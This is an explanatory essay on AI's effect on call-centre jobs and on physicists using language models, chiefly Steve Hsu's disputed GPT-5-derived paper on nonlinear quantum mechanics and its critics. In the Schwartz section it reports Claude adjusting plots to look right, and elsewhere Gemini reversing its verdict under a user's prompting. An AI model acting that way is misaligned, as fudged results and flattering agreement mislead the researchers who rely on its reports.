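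Timing alone can't show that chatbots caused it, since companies also cut support staff to save money or because customers use an app instead. Revelio's stronger evidence comes from middle-income countries, where call-centre headcount used to track other office and administrative jobs. After ChatGPT's launch, it stalled or fell while other white-collar work kept growing. A general slump is therefore unlikely to explain the change, although something else specific to call centres could still be responsible.

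Philippine contact centres and business process firms added roughly 60,000 workers in 2025, reaching 1.68 million, according to trade association figures cited by the economist JC Punongbayan in his Straits Times column *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). These figures cover more than call centres and stop before 2026. As Punongbayan points out, a growing total can hide jobs that AI has eliminated, and hiring might have been stronger without it. The industry has cut its best-case target for 2028 from 2.5 million workers to 2.14 million, but the old target required growth of 9.6% a year, so the cut may only correct an unrealistic plan.

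Both sets of figures can be right if work is moving to cheaper countries while the world total shrinks. The number of customer service representatives in the United States fell 3.7%, from 2,859,000 in 2023 to 2,753,000 in the latest count given by Contact Center Pipeline (2026). AI could be helping work move abroad. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that countries can trade labour more easily when language is less of a barrier.

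Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, goes further, arguing that AI has made the work cheaper and led companies to buy more of it. He notes that Philippine call-centre employment nearly doubled between 2016 and 2025. But much of that growth came before ChatGPT, and Revelio's falling world total is evidence against his explanation. Punongbayan cites a study in which AI assistance helped support workers resolve 15% more issues per hour. At that rate, employers need about 13% fewer people to resolve the same number of issues.

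None of this looks like a 600-foot wave yet. Losing half the jobs in five years would mean a fall of about 13% a year, and the Philippine total was still rising in 2025. Slow layoffs can't explain the gap, because call centres lose staff so quickly that they could shrink fast without layoffs. Contact Center Pipeline puts annual turnover in the United States at 30–45%. At 30%, an operator that stopped hiring would lose half its workers in about two years. If turnover elsewhere is close to that, a worldwide fall of 5.3% in almost three years means operators are still replacing nearly everyone who leaves.

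## Models that check each other, and the disputed physics paper

SuperFocus's output check compares a draft with trusted documents. Research in theoretical physics has no such documents, because nobody has written the answer down yet. By late 2025 Hsu was using language models for this kind of work. In *Theoretical Physics With Generative AI*, a solo episode of the Manifold podcast released in December 2025, he compared a model to a "brilliant but unreliable genius" in an office down the hall. This colleague has read everything and can fill a blackboard in seconds, but some of what they write is badly wrong.

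Hsu distinguished calculation errors, which he said were becoming rarer, from plausible ideas that are wrong. Typically, a model suggests that a technique from a distant area B would solve a problem in area A. A researcher who knows only A finds this exciting and may take many hours to discover that it leads nowhere. This happened to Hsu when a model recommended theorems from axiomatic quantum field theory, which derives its results from a fixed list of mathematical assumptions. He had to learn some of the subject before he saw that the theories he was studying probably violated those assumptions.

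He therefore thought the models could greatly help researchers who had published many papers, but he warned that others, even third- or fourth-year PhD students, could easily use them to produce a lot of subtly wrong work. He also thought that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, was further away than people would have said a year or two earlier.

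By summer 2026, Hsu thought models had advanced hugely. Most researchers he knew were using them daily, and physicists and mathematicians expected them to become as useful to a senior professor as a very good graduate student or postdoc. He still put them slightly below the very best human researchers and warned that they could lead people into fruitless work. He was more optimistic about the future, saying that models could begin to improve their own designs significantly within a year or two. He sees designing a neural network as similar to research in physics, so he treats progress in one as a sign of progress in the other.

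### How the method works

Hsu's remedy for unreliable models is the generator–verifier method, in which one model call proposes an answer and separate calls look for errors in it. The researcher asks a model for a derivation, for example, and pastes the result into a fresh session of the same model or a different one. In his example prompt, Hsu tells the verifier that it is a world-class theoretical physicist and asks it to review every equation and reasoning step and list the problems. The objections go back to a generator, which revises the derivation, and another verifier checks the revision. The cycle continues until the verifiers stop finding problems or clearly won't agree, and an expert still has to judge the result.

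For his physics paper, Hsu mainly used OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen-Max. He added DeepSeek V3.1 and Grok-4 for the final rounds, according to The Decoder. He did much of this by hand and later built a prototype that partly automates it in a web browser.

The best evidence that such a procedure helps comes from contest mathematics. Hsu (2026), in *How useful is AI for research?*, cites Yichen Huang and Lin Yang, who put several leading models through a cycle of checking and revision. Their system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, while the models alone typically solved one. Contest problems have a fixed question, however, whereas a researcher may be wrong about which question a calculation answers.

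Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of every 100 proposals are wrong, and that a verifier misses a quarter of the wrong ones but never rejects a correct one. It accepts 80 correct proposals and 5 wrong ones, so about 6% of accepted answers are wrong. A second verifier that also misses a quarter, independently of the first, accepts 1.25 of those five on average, which cuts the share to about 1.5%. But if the second verifier misses the same errors as the first, the share stays at about 6%, and adding more such verifiers doesn't reduce it.

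Hsu allows for this with a rule of thumb that treats persistent disagreement among models as a strong warning and agreement as more moderate support. When he passed the axiomatic suggestion around, one model would call it fruitful and the next would call it wrong, and they never agreed. A real verifier also rejects some good work, so a rejection isn't proof of an error. If the verifier above wrongly rejected 10% of the correct proposals, it would reject 23 proposals in all, and 15 of those would be wrong. A rejection would then raise the chance of an error from 20% to 65%.

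Agreement is harder to interpret when the models have read one another's answers. In one calculation for the paper, Gemini and Qwen-Max at first got a different result from GPT-5. After several more rounds they agreed with GPT-5's answer, which Hsu then checked himself and believes is right. But a verifier that changes its answer after seeing another model's work doesn't independently confirm that work, and the same process could lead several models to agree on a mistake.

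### A condition proposed by GPT-5

The paper began as a test of how well GPT-5 could read an article that Hsu had published in 2014 with C. M. Ho, on whether quantum mechanics might be slightly nonlinear. The Schrödinger equation, which describes how a quantum state changes over time, is linear, so adding two solutions gives another solution. In the 1980s Steven Weinberg studied versions in which the change also depends on the state itself, for instance on the average result a measurement would give. Nicolas Gisin and Joseph Polchinski soon showed that such theories would allow faster-than-light signals.

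Hsu asked GPT-5 to compare this work with treatments based on quantum field theory, which describes fields that fill all of space. He thought GPT-5 summarised the article well. It then offered to redo the analysis in a formalism developed by Sin-Itiro Tomonaga and Julian Schwinger.

Relativity has no universal "now", so physicists can slice spacetime into successive moments in many ways, and their predictions shouldn't depend on the slicing. Picture one slice as a flexible sheet that can bulge forward in time, first at a point x and then at a point y. If the points are too far apart for light to pass between them, making the bulges in the opposite order should give the same result. GPT-5 worked out what this requires when the evolution includes a state-dependent term. Hsu (2025), in *Relativistic Covariance and Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics*, gives the condition as

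[H(x), N_y] + [N_x, H(y)] + [N_x, N_y] + iħ(δ_y N_x − δ_x N_y) = 0

Here H(x) is the ordinary energy density at x, and N_x is the nonlinear term added to it. The bracket [A, B] means AB − BA, which is zero when the order of A and B makes no difference. The term δ_y N_x is the change in N_x caused by a bulge at y.

Hsu applied the condition to three kinds of theory. In a Weinberg-type theory, the added term is λ⟨O(x)⟩O(x), where λ sets its strength and ⟨O(x)⟩ is the average value of some quantity O at the same point. This satisfies the condition as long as quantities at widely separated points commute (their bracket is zero), a requirement called microcausality. But Hsu argued that nonlinear evolution destroys microcausality, so the theory fails. In a second theory, the added term at x also depends on averages at other places, and this theory fails even with microcausality.

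The journal's referee had asked Hsu to test the third, a proposal by David Kaplan and Surjeet Rajendran. Their addition at a point x depends only on averages in x's past, which was supposed to keep the theory causal. But two distant points share part of their past, and Hsu calculated that this overlap is enough to violate the condition.

### Two accounts of the AI's role

Hsu submitted the paper to *Physics Letters B* under his own name. In the acknowledgements he wrote that he had used the models "primarily to check results, format latex, and explore related work". After the journal accepted the paper, he posted a companion article, *Theoretical Physics with Generative AI*, in which he wrote that "the main idea in the paper originated de novo from GPT-5" and that he had used the models extensively to perform calculations, find errors and generate the finished paper.

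These accounts don't match, because proposing the central idea is a much larger contribution than exploring related work. Someone who reads only the journal paper would not learn of the larger contribution. A commenter on *Theoretical Physics Slop* (2025), a blog post by the mathematical physicist Peter Woit, suspected that the paper broke the journal's rules on acknowledgement. In Hsu's favour, he volunteered the fuller account soon after the paper was accepted, and he published the prompts. His chief critic praised him for this openness.

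### Does the condition test the right thing?

That critic is Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist at University College London. Oppenheim (2025), in *Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the condition tests whether a theory is local, and that nonlinearity doesn't affect the result. He first applies it to ordinary linear theories. One whose energy is a sum of contributions from single points passes, while those that multiply quantities at separate points fail. He then makes each theory nonlinear by replacing one quantity with its average, and the results stay the same. The nonlinear version of the local theory is Weinberg's, which passes even though Gisin and Polchinski had found 35 years earlier that it conflicts with relativity.

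In his example, Alice and Bob each hold one of a pair of entangled particles. The particles' spins are opposite, but neither spin has a definite direction yet. A Weinberg-type term λ⟨Z⟩Z acts on Bob's particle, where Z is +1 for spin up and −1 for spin down. Before anyone measures, the average ⟨Z⟩ is zero, so the term is zero too. If Alice measures her particle and finds it up, Bob's is down, the average becomes −1, and the term becomes nonzero at once, however far away Bob is. Alice's measurement and Bob's Z commute, so a test based on commuting quantities misses the effect.

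A version of Gisin's argument shows how this could be used to send a message. Suppose Alice and Bob share many pairs, and Alice chooses her measurement direction. If she measures vertically, Bob's spins all point straight up or down, and the term, which rotates spins around the vertical axis, has no visible effect. If she measures at 45 degrees, half of Bob's spins tilt upwards one way and the other half point in the opposite direction. The average ⟨Z⟩ has opposite signs for the two halves, so the term rotates them in opposite directions. After a quarter turn, their horizontal parts point the same way, and Bob can detect this by measuring along that direction. He learns Alice's choice before light could have reached him. In linear quantum mechanics, the two halves would rotate in the same direction, so their horizontal parts would always cancel.

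Hsu replied in the comments under *We are in the era of Science Slop* (2025), a post on Oppenheim's blog, superposer. He pointed out that the Kaplan–Rajendran theory fails the condition even though its inventors believed it escaped the older objections, so the condition might be more powerful than Oppenheim thought. He also thought the question should be examined more closely using field theory. His reply is a reasonable defence of the condition's usefulness, but it doesn't explain why Weinberg's theory passes.

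The physicist Nirmalya Kajuri took a middle position in *AI's First Physics Paper*. He accepted Oppenheim's point but valued the condition as a way to catch theories whose nonlocality is hidden in their dependence on the state, as in Kaplan and Rajendran's. He also doubted the formalism as a foundation, because in the late 1990s Charles Torre and Madhavan Varadarajan showed that, in more than two spacetime dimensions, evolution between arbitrary slices generally doesn't correspond to a unitary operator, the kind that standard quantum mechanics uses. Hsu answered that their result concerns the accumulated change between distant slices, while his condition concerns tiny bulges. The two problems are separate, but that doesn't resolve Kajuri's doubt.

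### Diósi's objection

Lajos Diósi, of the Wigner Research Center in Budapest, disputed the argument Hsu needed to reject Weinberg's theory. Hsu had reasoned that nonlinear evolution differs for each starting state, so distant quantities are not guaranteed to keep commuting. Diósi (2026), in *Comment on "Relativistic covariance and nonlinear quantum mechanics"*, replies that the evolution is still unitary for any given starting state, which preserves microcausality. He concludes that the theory satisfies the condition and that its equation remains covariant, meaning that it works equally well for every slicing.

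Causality still fails, but for the reason in the Alice and Bob example, which requires entangled particles and a measurement that changes their shared state. Hsu had also cited his 2014 finding that nonlinearity instantly entangles distant objects. Diósi says that the nonlinearity in that article was nonlocal, and that a local nonlinearity creates no entanglement. Diósi and Oppenheim thus agree that Weinberg's theory satisfies Hsu's condition. Oppenheim says the resulting faster-than-light influence violates relativity's symmetry, whereas Diósi thinks the equation keeps the symmetry and loses only causality.

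*Unitary equivalence of Schrödinger and Heisenberg pictures survives in nonlinear quantum mechanics* (Diósi, September 2026) gives a more general proof. Diósi first solves the nonlinear equation for one starting state. The average in the equation is then a known function of time, so it can be treated like an ordinary outside force that varies with time. The equation with that force has a unitary solution U. Two quantities A and B become U†AU and U†BU, where U† undoes U. Their bracket [A, B] becomes U†[A, B]U, so it stays zero if it was zero at the start. Diósi works through examples with a spin, a moving particle and a field. The proof covers theories that depend on averages at the present moment, but it does not cover measurement.

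Diósi thanks Hsu for correspondence about the first comment, but Hsu doesn't appear to have published a reply to either paper. In summer 2026 he still described his own paper as "all correct" and attributed much of the hostility to the involvement of AI. Diósi's argument is short and looks decisive against the claim that microcausality breaks down in Weinberg's theory. It doesn't address Hsu's calculation for Kaplan and Rajendran's theory, which uses averages from the past.

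Physicists are still looking for a nonlinear theory that respects relativity. In *A relativistic gravitisation of quantum theory?*, Fedida and Kent (2026) propose one in which the nonlinear term at each point depends only on measurements in that point's past. In such a theory, Alice's measurement could not affect Bob's term until light had time to travel from her to him.

### What the verifiers missed

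Oppenheim asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro to review Hsu's paper, and none found the error until he pointed them towards it. Hsu's own verifiers had not stopped the paper either, and Google DeepMind's research assistant, Co-Scientist, which Hsu consulted at the end, agreed with the results. The models seem to share a blind spot, as in the arithmetic above, although this is one paper and the models are now about a year old.

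The models' later agreement with Oppenheim is weak evidence too. By his account, Gemini called the paper a breakthrough, then reversed itself as soon as he mentioned the earlier work. A fairer test would also check whether the models accept a false objection.

The wording of the verifier's prompt may be part of the problem. Hsu's example asks the model to check each equation and step, but Oppenheim's complaint is mainly about what the condition measures, so a model could check the algebra perfectly and still pass the paper. Asking it to find a theory that ought to fail the condition, and then check whether it does, might have worked better. The Decoder reports that Hsu suggests asking more specific questions and requesting citations.

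### Two results that experts checked

Other physicists have had more success. Matthew Schwartz of Harvard supervised Claude Opus 4.5 through a calculation about the spray of particles from colliding electrons and positrons. He reports in *Vibe physics* (2026) that the work took two weeks instead of the usual year and produced a new theorem. He had chosen a problem he was confident he could solve himself, and he needed that expertise to catch Claude's errors. Claude adjusted plots to make them look right, and it got the central formula wrong by carrying it over from a different physical system. Schwartz needed hours to confirm that this was the fault.

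He also had GPT and Gemini check Claude's work. They caught real errors, and he took agreement among all three as a good sign. But he found a few cases where all three missed the same terms.

A second result concerns gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. According to the Harvard Gazette (2026), GPT-5.2 Pro proposed a formula for a type of gluon scattering, and another OpenAI model proved it after running for 12 hours. The physicists then spent a week going through the solution by hand and writing it up. OpenAI says the formula also satisfies the Berends–Giele recursion relation, a standard way to build such results from simpler ones, and agrees with a theorem about what happens as one particle's energy becomes very small.

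Those checks didn't depend on any model's opinion. Hsu had a similar check available in Weinberg's theory, which physicists had known since 1990 to allow faster-than-light signals. When the theory passed his condition, he argued that microcausality must break down, rather than asking whether the condition could detect the problem.
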